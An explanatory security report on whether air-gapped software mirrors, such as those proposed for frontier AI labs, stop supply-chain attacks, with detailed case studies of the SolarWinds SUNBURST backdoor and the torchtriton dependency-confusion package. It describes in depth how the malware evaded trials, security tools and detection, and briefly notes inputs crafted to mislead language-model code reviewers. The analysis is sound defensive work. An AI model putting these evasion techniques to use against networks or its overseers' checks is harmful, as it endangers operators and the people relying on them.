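# Compromised software packages and updates, and whether an air-gapped mirror would have stopped them

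## How outside software gets into an isolated network

A software supply-chain attack plants malicious code in a program, library or update that people already trust, so that the victims install it themselves. Attackers have done this with a network-management product (SolarWinds Orion, 2020), a compression library that nearly every Linux distribution ships (xz-utils, 2024) and packages that machine-learning engineers install daily. Organisations often protect valuable secrets by cutting a network off from the internet. Defence and intelligence agencies have long done so, and a draft standard would extend the practice to the networks on which companies develop frontier AI models, the most capable of their day. But somebody still has to bring outside software into an isolated network, and malicious code can come with it.

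### Why the imports never stop

Such a network runs a lot of outside software. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe what an AI data centre runs: CUDA, Nvidia's software layer for programming its chips; PyTorch and TensorFlow, libraries for building and training models; Megatron Core and DeepSpeed, which supply optimised components for training very large models; and Slurm or Kubernetes, which assign work to machines. Most of these need other packages, called dependencies, which an installer fetches automatically. The operating system also has its own packages. Some machine-learning libraries try to download model weights while they run, so the operator has to bring those in beforehand.

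The software that an isolated network imports changes constantly. New chips need new drivers, and researchers want the library version that last month's paper used. Security fixes arrive too, and administrators of a disconnected system must download and install each one by hand, according to TechTarget's *air gapping*. Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time between the disclosure of a vulnerability and the first confirmed attack on it has fallen steeply since 2018. This matters less for an isolated network than for a connected one, because an outsider cannot reach the vulnerable machine directly, but an unpatched flaw still helps anyone who already has a foothold inside. Importing quickly gets the fixes in sooner, but waiting gives other people time to discover that a new version is malicious.

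Version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI developers, prohibits every external network connection but includes several controls for the data and code that must still come in. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and security specialists. "SL5" is Security Level 5, a RAND Corporation term for protection that could plausibly defeat the top-priority operations of the most capable state attackers. The controls on imports are needed because isolation restricts how software enters a network but doesn't change what the software contains, as Sonatype's *An Air Gap Doesn't Remove the Supply Chain* points out. This distinction holds, although Sonatype sells tools for managing software components and has an interest in the conclusion.

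### Air gaps, firewalls and caching proxies

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected network and the outside, so data crosses only by deliberate transfer. A widely used glossary definition, which Synac's *air gap* reproduces, requires that the two systems have no physical connection and that data passes between them "only manually, under human control", as when a person carries a disk from one computer to the other. That wording does not cover radio links. In 2022, participants on a mailing list of the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on security rules, discussed a proposal to add the words "or wirelessly". Josefowitz (2022) replied in *Definition of "Air Gapped"* that he would expect nobody to be able to overcome the separation without physical manipulation.

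A firewalled network has a route to the outside, and rules determine what may use it. According to the software vendor VIDIZMO, an administrator can add a rule to permit a licence check or a model download through a firewall, but not across an air gap, because there is no route. Firewall rules can also be wrong, and an attacker who finds a permitted destination can sometimes use it.

People can easily confuse an air-gapped mirror with a caching proxy because both serve packages from a local store. An air-gapped mirror is a copy of a software repository inside the isolated network, filled by transfers from a connected machine. A caching proxy immediately fetches any requested file it lacks from the public repository, over a connection that stays open, so the network behind it is not air-gapped even if people call the proxy a mirror. A malicious version can arrive minutes after its publication,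 as soon as one engineer asks for the latest release. The proxy's outbound requests could also give an attacker a return channel.

A data diode is a device that physically permits data to flow in only one direction. Under the glossary definition, a network with a diode has no air gap, because a cable joins the two sides and data can flow automatically, but VIDIZMO and other vendors count such a network as air-gapped. The disagreement matters more for malicious software coming in than for stolen data going out. A working inbound diode lets no data out, but one that feeds a mirror every hour admits new releases almost as fast as a proxy, with no person handling each transfer.

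Government guidance classes diodes, filters and similar equipment as cross domain solutions, which are systems that control the flow of data between networks with different levels of trust. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, says in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2025) that these systems can give otherwise isolated networks a controlled connection, even across an air gap.

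### One package, from its author to the isolated machine

Quillplot, an invented example, is a Python library that draws charts of training runs. Its maintainer keeps the source code in a public repository and accepts changes from volunteers. At this first stage, an attacker can add malicious code by submitting a change that the maintainer accepts without recognizing its purpose, or by using a stolen account. The maintainer could also add malicious code deliberately.

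To release version 2.4, the maintainer marks a snapshot of the source code as final, and an automated build system, usually a rented machine, turns it into files for distribution. Python packages come in two formats. A source distribution is an archive of source code with instructions for building it, while a wheel is already built, so an installer only has to unpack it. The build system downloads compilers and other tools, each of which can alter the result. An attacker who controls the build or one of those tools can add code to the released files without changing the repository, so reading the repository will not reveal it.

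The build system then uploads the files to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository from which pip, Python's standard installer, downloads by default. The upload needs a credential, and anyone who steals it can publish a "quillplot 2.4" that never passed through the source repository or the build system. PyPI makes new files available without waiting for review, and a malicious version stays there until PyPI's administrators or the project remove it. The time between publication and removal or public disclosure is the exposure window. Quillplot's dependencies have their own authors, build systems and credentials, and an attacker who takes over any of these also reaches quillplot's users. Attackers also publish packages under names that resemble popular ones and wait for someone to mistype. The people, build systems and repositories up to this point make up the package's upstream.

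The isolated network's operator then uses a staging machine, connected to the internet, to download quillplot and its dependencies. Somebody checks the files, writes them to a disk or sends them through a one-way device, and loads them into the internal mirror. An attacker who controls the staging machine can replace files after the download and falsify the results of any check that runs there. The disk can carry malware unrelated to quillplot. An insider with write access to the mirror can add anything to it. Finally, an engineer inside the network runs the usual install command, and pip, which the operator has configured to use the mirror instead of PyPI, installs quillplot 2.4.

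A malicious file does nothing until its code runs. When the code first runs depends on the file's format and on where the attacker put it.

| Moment | Where | What makes the package's code run |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Upstream build system, or the operator's own if it rebuilds packages | Build instructions and build tools run in order to produce the files |
| Download | Staging machine | For a source distribution, pip may run build code just to learn the package's dependencies; a plain file copy runs nothing |
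| Install | Machine inside | pip builds a source distribution on the spot; Linux system packages can run scripts with administrator rights; pip only unpacks a wheel |
| Interpreter start | Machine inside | A package can leave a start-up file that Python processes at every launch, whether or not the program uses the package |
| Import | Machine inside | A program loads the library |
| Service start | Machine inside | A long-running service loads the library when it launches, perhaps at the next reboot and with high privileges |

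Packages are normally built and downloaded on connected machines, where an air gap offers no protection. Malicious code that runs during download can use the staging machine's internet connection and any passwords stored there, and it is one step away from the disk that will be carried inside. An operator can avoid this risk by accepting only wheels or by using a mirroring tool that copies files without building them. Accepting only wheels also prevents package code from running during installation by pip, but a malicious wheel can still run code the next time anyone starts Python on that machine for any purpose.

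### How the official rules handle a transfer

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (last updated September 2026) contains the newest official rules for carrying data by hand. Staff must scan everything they import for malicious and active content. Anything that fails a check is quarantined until someone reviews it and approves or refuses its release. People who transfer data are accountable for the transfers, and a log records every import and export. Ideally, each entry shows who authorised the transfer and why, what moved, when, how, and between which places. Staff must verify part of the log at least monthly, or all of it if the system holds SECRET or TOP SECRET material.

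These rules cover data in general, and they fit software awkwardly. A filter can flag or strip out active content in a document, such as a macro, because it is unusual there, but a Python package is all active content. A scanner can compare the package with known malware, which helps against old attacks and new ones that resemble them. It will probably still miss a few unfamiliar malicious lines in a large library whose legitimate code also opens files and network connections.

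Thiergart and colleagues go further, requiring all external data, including code, to go first to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Only data that passes screening may continue. They also warn of inputs that attackers design to mislead a language model reviewing code. The organisation must record which version of a detector screened which data, so that it can repeat the scan when detectors improve. This is useful for a mirror, because a malicious package may sit there for months before anyone outside identifies it.

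The draft is less clear about human review. Its summary says all external data stays in staging until automated detection and human review are complete. The detailed control requires human review only for items that the automated system flagged or could not process, and lets reviewers examine just a sample of those. Under the detailed control, no one reviews code at this stage if the detector misses it. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detection of adversarial content is insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and they call detection an open research problem.

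What happens to software after it enters depends on which part of the network it reaches. Thiergart and colleagues distinguish "weight enclaves", the subnetworks with direct access to a protected model's weights, where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run. The wider network is deliberately looser, and researchers and AI systems there can run experimental code that has not passed full human review, in confined environments with limited privileges. So the same quillplot release could fail to run in an enclave but run in a researcher's sandbox.

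Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) revised its approach to transferring data between networks in May 2026. The NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) rejects the idea that a single appliance between two networks can eliminate risk, and advises organisations to start with the data flows they need. The guidance is for organisations that expect targeted attacks from people who can develop or obtain exploits for unknown flaws. It treats a transfer as a pipeline of functions that each add some confidence in the data, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, and the agency is phasing out its older design patterns for import and export.

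The consultancy Logiq describes small sites that rely on removable media and a scanning station, and larger programmes that use automated one-way transfer and formal release procedures. For the stage before transfer, WhiteFiber, an infrastructure vendor, lists approved source repositories, an integrity check and a security scan. Nexor's *Importing Patches to a Secure Network*, an account of a diode that brings patches to a British government agency, criticises hand-carrying, calling air gaps labour-intensive and prone to poor operational practice. Nexor sells the diode and so has an interest in the criticism, but tired staff who approve a disk without checking it properly are a real weakness in any procedure that depends on them.

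### Three ways to fill a mirror

Scanning aside, an operator has to decide which versions to admit at all.

A snapshot import periodically copies whatever the upstream repository offers at that moment into the mirror. The mirror receives a malicious quillplot 2.4 if it is on PyPI when the nightly copy runs, but not if PyPI removed it an hour earlier. In that case, the operator may never learn of it. A mirror that only adds files keeps serving the malicious version after PyPI removes it, until somebody deletes it from the mirror.

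With a delayed import, the operator accepts only versions that are older than a set hold period and still available upstream. The delay gives other users and security companies time to find malicious code, and the availability check excludes versions withdrawn as a result. A seven-day hold, for example, keeps out anything that PyPI withdraws within a week of its release. The method fails against code that stays unnoticed for longer than the hold. It also delays urgent security fixes unless the operator makes exceptions, which an attacker could try to exploit by presenting a malicious release as a fix.

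In a reviewed import, the operator admits only named versions of software, after inspecting them or rebuilding them from source. NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which Thiergart and colleagues build on, includes controls for restricting authorised software to specific versions and for assessing an update before accepting it.

Inspecting and rebuilding catch different things. Rebuilding a package from its public source removes code that an attacker added on the upstream build system or uploaded with a stolen credential, provided that the operator's own build tools are clean. It does not remove malicious code in the source itself. Inspection can find that code, but only if the reviewer recognises it, and the reviewer has to cover the dependencies as well. For a large training stack, this means a great deal of mostly dull reading, and reviewers will be strongly tempted to approve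 small version changes on trust.

Neither the Australian transfer guidelines nor the SL5 draft sets a minimum age for imported software. An operator could satisfy the Australian guidelines by scanning a snapshot and logging its import.

### What hashes, signatures and attestations prove

Most procedures include an integrity check, and it is easy to credit such a check with more than it can establish.

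A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, which is 256 bits long for SHA-256, a common choice. Changing a single character of the file produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one. If the hash of the file on the internal mirror matches a reference value, the file is, for all practical purposes, identical to the one used to compute that value. What a match shows therefore depends on where the reference value came from. If the operator recorded it after reviewing quillplot 2.4, a match shows that nobody has altered the file since the review. A match with a value copied from PyPI along with the file shows only that the download and the transfer did not damage it. This check would not detect a malicious release uploaded by an attacker, because PyPI publishes the correct hash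 of that release too.

A vendor computes a digital signature from a file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the vendor had read them. Many vendors sign automatically at the end of the build, so code that an attacker inserts earlier receives a genuine signature, as happened with the altered SolarWinds Orion updates. Someone who steals the key can also produce valid signatures. NIST's catalogue, in a passage that Thiergart and colleagues reprint, calls code signing "an effective method to protect against malicious code", but it protects only against code added after signing. The same catalogue warns elsewhere that commercial software may itself contain backdoors and logic bombs (code that waits for a date or condition before it acts).

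A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source and build system produced a package. For quillplot, it would name the repository, the exact state of the source and the automated build process. An operator who knows what those should be, and who refuses files without a matching statement, can detect a release that a thief uploaded from elsewhere with a stolen credential. A hash from PyPI or the mere presence of a signature would not reveal that. But the attestation covers only origin, so it will still correctly name the repository and build process if the malicious change was in the repository or if an attacker subverted a tool inside the official build process.

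These checks compare a file, or its history, with what is expected, but none examines what the code does when it runs. They can maintain an operator's existing confidence in the upstream but can't add to it. The operator still needs them, because without them a review on the staging machine gives no assurance about the file that reaches the mirror.

### Entry, execution and effect

An air gap may stop one part of an attack but not another, so asking whether it would have stopped the attack is too broad. Three narrower questions separate the parts.

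Whether the malicious code would have entered the isolated network, on the mirror or on any other machine inside, depends on the import method and the exposure window. The same code may enter through a snapshot import and be kept out by a delayed one.

Whether a machine inside the network would have run a compromised package depends on the package's format, whether anyone inside installs and uses it, and any conditions the attacker wrote into the code, such as requiring a particular operating system.

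Whether the malicious code could have had its intended effect on an isolated network depends on what its payload, the part that does what the attacker wants, needs from outside. Many payloads have to send stolen data out. Others wait for orders over a command-and-control channel, which the code also uses to report to its makers.

Suppose that an attacker steals quillplot's upload credential and publishes a wheel of version 2.4 that contains malware. When imported, the malware collects access keys from the machine and sends them to a server on the internet. The isolated network's nightly snapshot copies the wheel while it is still on PyPI. The file's hash matches and the scanner doesn't recognize the malware, so staff load the wheel into the mirror. The next morning, a researcher installs quillplot and imports it to draw a chart. The malware runs and collects the keys, but the network has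 no route to the attacker's server. The connection attempt fails at once or hangs until it times out, and the keys stay on the machine.

That result has limits. If someone had tried quillplot on the staging machine first, the payload would have sent that machine's keys to the attacker. A hanging connection may also stall the researcher's job, even though that wasn't the attacker's aim. And if the payload saves the keys in an ordinary-looking log file, a member of staff may later carry that file out for a legitimate reason. The Australian guidelines require checks of manual exports for unsuitable protective markings, and keyword checks of text from SECRET and TOP SECRET systems, but a file of stolen keys may contain no suspicious marking or keyword.

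The outcome would also have been different if the attacker had changed a few lines of code to delete the researcher's files. Deleting files requires no contact with a server, so the missing route would not have stopped the payload.

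## The SolarWinds Orion update, 2020

SolarWinds sells Orion, software that administrators use to monitor the servers, routers and other devices on a network. Attackers broke into the company in 2019, and from March 2020 its ordinary Orion updates contained a backdoor, code that lets an outsider control the machine it runs on. The security company FireEye disclosed the backdoor on 13 December 2020. The US government attributes the operation to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Unlike the malware in the quillplot example, which tried to send out stolen keys as soon as it ran, the Orion backdoor stayed inactive for about two weeks, then checked the system it was running on and contacted the attackers for instructions.

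An isolated network might well run Orion, since it needs monitoring as much as any other network and Orion can do this from inside. Orion is also an attractive target because administrators commonly give it "pervasive privileges" over the devices it monitors, as CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* points out. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps protect civilian government networks.

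### How the backdoor got into a signed update

The attackers first entered SolarWinds' network on 4 September 2019, according to The Hacker News (2021). By October they were testing whether they could alter Orion. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack* (2020) describes Orion files from that month to which the attackers had added empty classes (named units of code that did nothing).

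They then automated the change with a program called SUNSPOT, which they installed on the machines that built Orion. The security company CrowdStrike helped SolarWinds investigate and published a technical analysis, *SUNSPOT*. Every second, SUNSPOT checked for the Microsoft tool that turns source code into a finished program, as SecurityWeek explains. When the tool was building Orion, SUNSPOT replaced one source file with a version that included the backdoor. After the build, it restored the original file and deleted its temporary copy, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CrowdStrike's summary, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Injecting a Backdoor into SolarWinds Orion* (2021), explains that the attackers also gave SUNSPOT several safeguards against failed builds because these might have alerted the developers.

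The malicious source code was among Orion's files only while a build was running. A developer who read the source between builds would have found nothing wrong with it. Rebuilding Orion from clean source on a clean machine would have removed the backdoor, but customers could not do this because SolarWinds sells Orion as a finished product, without the source.

The backdoor, which FireEye named SUNBURST, was almost 4,000 lines of code in a library file of about one megabyte that Orion loads whenever it runs. The attackers used names that resembled those in the surrounding code, and they compressed and encoded the backdoor's text strings. A small addition to one of Orion's routine background jobs started SUNBURST alongside the normal work, so Orion kept behaving as usual. SolarWinds then signed the file with the backdoor in it. CISA's *Malware Analysis Report* states that one such file was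 compiled on 24 March 2020 and had a valid signature.

Administrators then downloaded the update from SolarWinds' website and installed it as usual, according to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*. FireEye found that SolarWinds had signed several altered updates between March and May. CISA lists five affected versions, two of them release candidates.

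FireEye disclosed the attack 264 days after the first known signature. SC Media reports that SolarWinds later identified two customer support inquiries that seem to have been about the attack. One of the altered updates was still available for some hours after the disclosure, according to AlgoSec's *Sunburst Backdoor*.

### Who received it, and whom the attackers pursued

The best-known number in the case, 18,000, is how many customers were sent the altered update, according to Lahav's *SUNBURST Backdoor C2 Communication Protocol*, written for the security company Cynet. SecurityWeek reports that only a few hundred of them interested the attackers and received additional malware.

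CyberScoop reports that the attackers infiltrated at least nine federal agencies and about 100 private companies. This count covers the whole campaign, in which they also used software other than Orion, so it is not simply the number of organisations they chose to pursue from the 18,000. CISA was also investigating intrusions by what looked like the same group at organisations where it had found no affected copy of Orion.

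If there were 18,000 recipients and a few hundred further attacks, the attackers exploited perhaps 1–2% of recipients. Technical records also suggest that the share was small. Lahav examined a partial public list of 1,460 domain names that copies of SUNBURST had looked up, and found only one reply that would have moved a copy on to full remote control.

### The checks before first contact

SUNBURST did nothing visible until it had satisfied itself about the machine it was on. Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin (2020), in *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details*, an analysis for FireEye's Mandiant division, set out the conditions:

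1. The process that loaded the library had to be Orion's own service. An analyst who loaded the file into some other program would have seen nothing happen.
2. The file had to have been on the disk for 12 to 14 days, with the exact threshold chosen at random. One of Orion's regular background tasks kept calling the code, so it tried again until enough time had passed.
3. The machine had to belong to a Windows domain, a group of computers whose accounts an organisation manages centrally.
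4. The domain's name could not contain "test" or "solarwinds", or match a short list that included "lab.local" and "dev.local". Eckels and colleagues suspect that the listed names were SolarWinds' internal domains.
5. The machine had to be able to look up the internet name api.solarwinds.com. If it could not, SUNBURST stopped and tried again at a random later time.

Between the waiting period and the domain check, SUNBURST read a setting in Orion's configuration file that recorded whether the attackers had already disabled the malware.

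The last condition tests for a connection to the outside by looking up a legitimate SolarWinds name in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numeric addresses. A computer sends its query to a nearby DNS server, called a resolver, which passes it on to other servers until one has the answer. A SolarWinds name was a sensible choice because a lookup from an Orion server would not seem odd. Pearce (2021) writes in *Malware Analysis Report for SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory report, that the test keeps the malware from making DNS requests that might raise an alarm "in an air-gapped environment". The test has this effect whether or not the attackers had air gaps in mind.

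SUNBURST also searched for security software. Sophos' *How SunBurst malware does defense evasion* counts 137 process names on the malware's list, including antivirus products and tools for capturing network traffic. If any of these was running, SUNBURST stopped until later. For certain security services, it instead changed a Windows setting so that they would not start after the next reboot.

The published analyses disagree about when this search took place. Pearce places it after the five conditions and holds that SUNBURST changed nothing on the machine until they were met. FireEye and CISA's malware analysts place it before the lookup of api.solarwinds.com. If they are right, SUNBURST could have disabled an isolated server's antivirus software before detecting that the server had no connection. The spying would still have failed, but the server would have been less protected against anything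 else that got in.

### Two stages of command and control

Once its checks had passed, SUNBURST sent information to the attackers through DNS. It looked up a generated name ending in avsvmcloud.com, a domain whose DNS server the attackers ran. The first part of the name encoded an identifier for the machine and up to 14 characters of the victim's Windows domain name, which often reveals the organisation. Symantec's *How a Rare DGA Helped Attacker Communications Fly Under the Radar* stresses that the infected computer never contacted the attackers' server directly. It sent the query to its usual resolver, and normal DNS resolution passed it on to that server.

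SUNBURST treated the numeric address in the reply as a code and never connected to it. Depending on the range the address fell in, SUNBURST kept reporting, went back to waiting or switched itself off permanently. From these exchanges, the attackers could read the names of the organisations that had installed the compromised update, pick the few they wanted and shut down the copies elsewhere. SUNBURST paused for a random time, up to nine hours, between lookups.

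The attackers added the name of another server to the DNS reply for an organisation they wanted. SUNBURST then contacted that server over ordinary web protocols, either HTTP or its encrypted form, HTTPS. Its messages imitated those of the Orion Improvement Program, a real SolarWinds scheme, and the server hid its commands in what looked like an ordinary technical file. The attackers could use this channel to list and stop processes, read and change files, restart the machine and run their own programs.

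The attackers used SUNBURST mainly to install better tools. In at least one case they deployed a loader called TEARDROP to start Cobalt Strike, a suite of intrusion tools. As Pearce notes, they no longer needed SUNBURST after that. They explored the victim's network manually, stole passwords and moved from machine to machine in search of valuable accounts.

SUNBURST therefore did little on its own. Every step towards the attackers' goal depended on a reply from outside, and most also depended on a person deciding what to do next. The malware contained no instruction to find a particular file or damage a particular system.

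### Would an isolated network have let it in?

The altered update would almost certainly have reached an air-gapped network that ran Orion if its operator kept the software up to date. A snapshot import would have copied it like any other update. Delaying imports would only have postponed its arrival, since even with a six-month hold the March release would have been imported by late September.

The usual integrity checks would have passed as well. The file's hash matched SolarWinds' copy because that copy was also malicious, and the signature was genuine. Even a provenance attestation, had SolarWinds issued one, would have named the correct source code and build system, because the attackers had subverted the build system.

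A trial on a separate machine would probably have missed the backdoor too. SUNBURST would still have been dormant during a trial of a few days. In a longer trial, it would have stopped if the machine belonged to no Windows domain, if the domain name contained "test", or if someone was recording network traffic with a common tool. If the machine met all of SUNBURST's conditions and had an internet connection, the trial would have been worse than none, because SUNBURST would have contacted the attackers from that machine, which it could not do from inside the air-gapped network.

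The remaining option was to inspect the finished file, which was possible because, as AlgoSec found, anyone could easily reconstruct readable code from the library with a standard tool. A reviewer who compared the new version with the previous one would have seen a large new class full of encoded text, and a routine patch shouldn't need to hide its text. But the reviewer would have had to read the compiled contents of a trusted supplier's signed update, file by file, and recognise hostile code written to look like the rest of Orion. Microsoft judged that the code looked normal at first glance. An import review that covered only release notes, a malware scan and a signature check would have approved the update.

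### Would it have run, and to what effect?

The SUNBURST backdoor would have started on any server with the altered version of Orion, connected or not, because its library loaded with Orion's service. On an isolated server that belonged to a Windows domain with an unremarkable name, it would have got as far as looking up api.solarwinds.com. No resolver could have answered, so the lookup would have failed then and at each later attempt. The attackers would not have exchanged any data with the server or learned that it existed.

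Some isolated networks, however, do answer lookups for outside names. Their administrators configure an internal resolver to give the same reply to every name it doesn't know, often the address of a local machine that logs stray requests. Eckels and colleagues describe the check as requiring only that the name resolve. On that description alone, a resolver that answered everything with a private address, one reserved for internal use, would satisfy the check. SUNBURST would then look up a name under avsvmcloud.com and get another private address. Eckels and colleagues list the private ranges among those that make the backdoor shut itself off permanently, so the network would have disabled SUNBURST by accident.

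Two closer readings of the code contradict this result. Sophos found that SUNBURST stops if the lookup of api.solarwinds.com returns an internal address. Lahav agrees and adds that the check also rejects loopback and multicast addresses, which he says defeats the "catch-all" resolvers that analysts use. So a resolver that returns a private address for every lookup would have left SUNBURST dormant but still trying, without triggering its off switch.

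SUNBURST would have reached the off switch only if its first lookup returned a public address and its second a private one. That could happen if an administrator had copied SolarWinds' real public address into the internal resolver, perhaps to stop Orion's error messages, and had every other name resolve to the logging machine. The outcomes below are inferences from published descriptions of the code, not observations from an isolated network.

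| How the internal resolver treats outside names | Result of the api.solarwinds.com check | What SUNBURST would do next |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no answer | Fails | Stop, and try again later |
| Gives a private address for every name | Fails | Stop, and try again later |
| Gives a public address for SolarWinds' name and a private one for all others | Passes | Look up the attackers' domain, receive a private address and switch itself off |
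| Passes questions on to the internet | Passes | Report the victim's domain name to the attackers and wait for orders |

A network whose DNS resolver forwards queries to the internet has no air gap, but its owner may believe that it does. Administrators sometimes block a server's direct connections to the internet and forget that it can still send queries through the resolver. Because SUNBURST's first stage needed only DNS, it could have reported to the attackers from such a server and received their coded replies. The block would have stopped the second stage, in which SUNBURST had to open a web connection itself.

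### What CISA told Senator Wyden

Victims who had cut their Orion servers off from the internet provide the closest thing to a field test. In February 2021 Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, asked CISA why federal agencies had not put properly configured firewalls in front of their Orion servers, and whether blocking outgoing connections could have neutralised the malware. SolarWinds' chief executive had told Wyden's office that Orion did not need to contact unknown servers on the internet.

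CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, agreed in a letter dated 3 June 2021 that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections to the internet "would have neutralized the malware" (described in The Hill's *Cyber agency says SolarWinds hack could have been deterred*). CISA had also seen such firewalls block the backdoor's attempts to connect on some victims' networks ("several", according to techpartner.news' *SolarWinds hackers could have been waylaid by simple countermeasure*), and the attackers had gone no further there.

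Wales had two reservations, which Security Magazine's *CISA believes SolarWinds attack could have been prevented with simple countermeasures* quotes in full. He said that the measure does not work against every type of intrusion, and that some agencies may be unable to adopt it because of their operational requirements. CISA's findings support the first reservation. In some of the intrusions it investigated, attackers got in by guessing a password or using a poorly secured administrator account that was reachable from outside, and a firewall around Orion does not prevent either. On the second, security specialists told SC Media that blocking connections alone would not have been enough, and pointed to the many separate firewall rules that organisations have to maintain at the edge of their networks.

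CISA's observation is weak evidence by itself, because the attackers pursued perhaps one or two recipients in a hundred. A handful of firewalled networks would most likely have escaped further attack even without their firewalls. The agency's conclusion is still convincing because SUNBURST could not receive orders without a reply from outside, and the firewalls were seen blocking its attempts to get one. An air gap removes the route that a firewall blocks, so the conclusion should hold at least as well for an isolated network, provided that the isolation covers DNS.

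### Dormant is not removed

On an isolated network, SUNBURST would most likely have been installed and started, but achieved nothing its makers wanted. That is a good result for the operator, but the backdoor would still have been on the server, inside a program with wide privileges, and Orion's background task would have kept calling it.

Any of several ordinary events could then have activated the backdoor. An administrator might have opened a temporary link so that a vendor could fix a fault, or set the resolver to forward queries. Somebody might have moved the server to a connected network after a reorganisation. The waiting period would have ended long before. The next lookup of api.solarwinds.com would have succeeded, and the attackers would have learned the name of an organisation that had isolated itself. Such an organisation might well have interested them.

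From mid-December 2020, connecting an isolated copy of SUNBURST to the internet would have done less harm. FireEye, Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy arranged for names under avsvmcloud.com to lead to an address in one of the ranges that switch SUNBURST off. Connected copies shut themselves down at their next lookup, unless the attackers had already moved on to a second server. An isolated copy made no such lookups, so it could not receive the signal. If somebody connected it later, the first reply from that domain would have disabled it, provided the defenders still controlled the domain. This protection was specific to this case, because it depended on SUNBURST having an off switch and on researchers discovering how it worked.

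The off switch wasn't entirely permanent either. SUNBURST stored the setting in one of Orion's standard configuration files, and Pearce warns that a patch that overwrote that file could have let the backdoor try again.

CISA's alert put networks where the malicious file had made no outside contact in the same category as those where it had made only its first-stage lookups. CISA advised the owners of both kinds of network not to resume using Orion until they had investigated, rebuilt the platform, and changed every password and other secret that the affected server had used. The advice reflects how little an owner could tell from the outside about what a privileged program had been doing.

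An isolated operator would also have had more trouble than most discovering the compromise. FireEye urged defenders to check for lookups of the attackers' domain, but a dormant copy never made any. Its only outgoing request was for api.solarwinds.com, which a healthy Orion server might also request. The operator would have had to hear of the disclosure from outside and compare the affected versions with a record of what had come in. The transfer logs that the Australian guidelines require would help if the entry for a routine patch in the spring of 2020 gave its exact version number.

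## The torchtriton package in PyTorch nightly builds, 2022

In 2022, two years after the Orion attack came to light, somebody got malicious code into PyTorch installations by registering a package name that nobody had claimed. This didn't require breaking into any systems, whereas the Orion attackers had spent months inside a company's network and tampered with its build machines.

Besides stable releases, PyTorch publishes nightly builds, made automatically from the latest source code for people who want new features early. In late 2022 the Linux nightly builds depended on torchtriton, PyTorch's own build of Triton, a language and compiler for custom deep-learning operations. PyTorch served torchtriton from its own package index, a server that installers can search alongside PyPI, but had not registered the name on PyPI, and a stranger registered it there. According to PyTorch, people who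 installed a Linux nightly build with pip from 25 to 30 December 2022 got the stranger's package.

This kind of attack is called dependency confusion. An installer searches several repositories for a package and takes an attacker's package from one of them instead of the package with the same name that the user wanted from another. The user doesn't mistype anything and, if the package is a dependency, may never see its name. The Hacker News reports that the security researcher Alex Birsan first documented the technique in February 2021.

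### How pip chose

PyTorch explained the choice by writing that "the PyPI index takes precedence". But according to pip's documentation, pip checks every configured location, gives none of them priority, and selects the best match by version number. *PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023), a proposal to change Python's packaging standards, explains that pip lists all files with the package's name on all the indexes, discards any that fail the user's recorded hashes or don't suit the machine, and picks the best of the rest, wherever it came from.

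The version numbers fit pip's description. The false package was version 3.0.0, according to LinuxSecurity and Safety's vulnerability database entry, *PyPi* (2023). The evidence for the genuine package's version is less direct. Anaconda's *torchtriton*, which lists PyTorch's nightly packages for a different installer, starts at 2.0.0 and 2.0.0+0d7e753227. The characters after the plus sign are a local label that identifies a particular build. *PEP 766* (Sarahan, 2024) notes that labelled versions take precedence over unlabelled ones and that PyPI forbids the labels. Pip would therefore have chosen PyTorch's labelled 2.0.0 over a false 2.0.0 on PyPI, but it chose the false 3.0.0 over PyTorch's version.

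PyTorch was right that pip installed the PyPI copy of torchtriton that week, but its own repair shows that it was wrong to say PyPI takes precedence. PyTorch renamed the dependency pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package under the new name on PyPI so that nobody else could take it. *PyTorch Dependency Confusion Attack*, a blog post by adamcysec, gives the dummy's version number as 0.0.1 and also concludes that pip favours the highest version, not PyPI. If PyPI took precedence, pip would have installed the dummy instead of the genuine library, breaking the nightly builds.

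pip only compares versions that satisfy the request. A nightly build that demanded one exact build of torchtriton would have ruled out 3.0.0, so the requirement was presumably looser than that. Some people also asked for the package directly. In a forum thread from early 2023, *Triton installation and requires grad mismatch*, a user quotes PyTorch's page on torch.compile, a feature that speeds up models. The install command on that page named torchtriton without a version and added PyTorch's index to the default one, PyPI.

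### What the binary collected

The false package worked, and Aqua Security's *In-depth Analysis of the PyTorch Dependency Confusion Administered Malware* found only two differences between it and the genuine one. One was an added binary, a compiled program that ran when another program imported triton. PyTorch does not import triton by default, so someone who installed a nightly build and used only its ordinary functions would have had the malware on disk without running it. But people often installed nightly builds that winter to try the new compilation features, and those users were the most likely to import triton.

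The binary collected the machine's name, the current user and directory, the addresses of its DNS servers, the list of user accounts and all environment variables, which often hold passwords and access tokens. It also read the user's Git settings, everything in the folder for SSH keys (which log a user in to other machines) and the first 1,000 files in the home directory. It sent all of this out in DNS queries, except for files of about 100 kilobytes or more.

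SC Media cites more than 2,300 downloads, and Edge Infrastructure Review's *Machine learning framework PyTorch faces supply chain attack over the holiday season* gives 2,386. The number of machines that lost data could be much lower, because automated systems also download packages and not everyone who installed the package imported triton.

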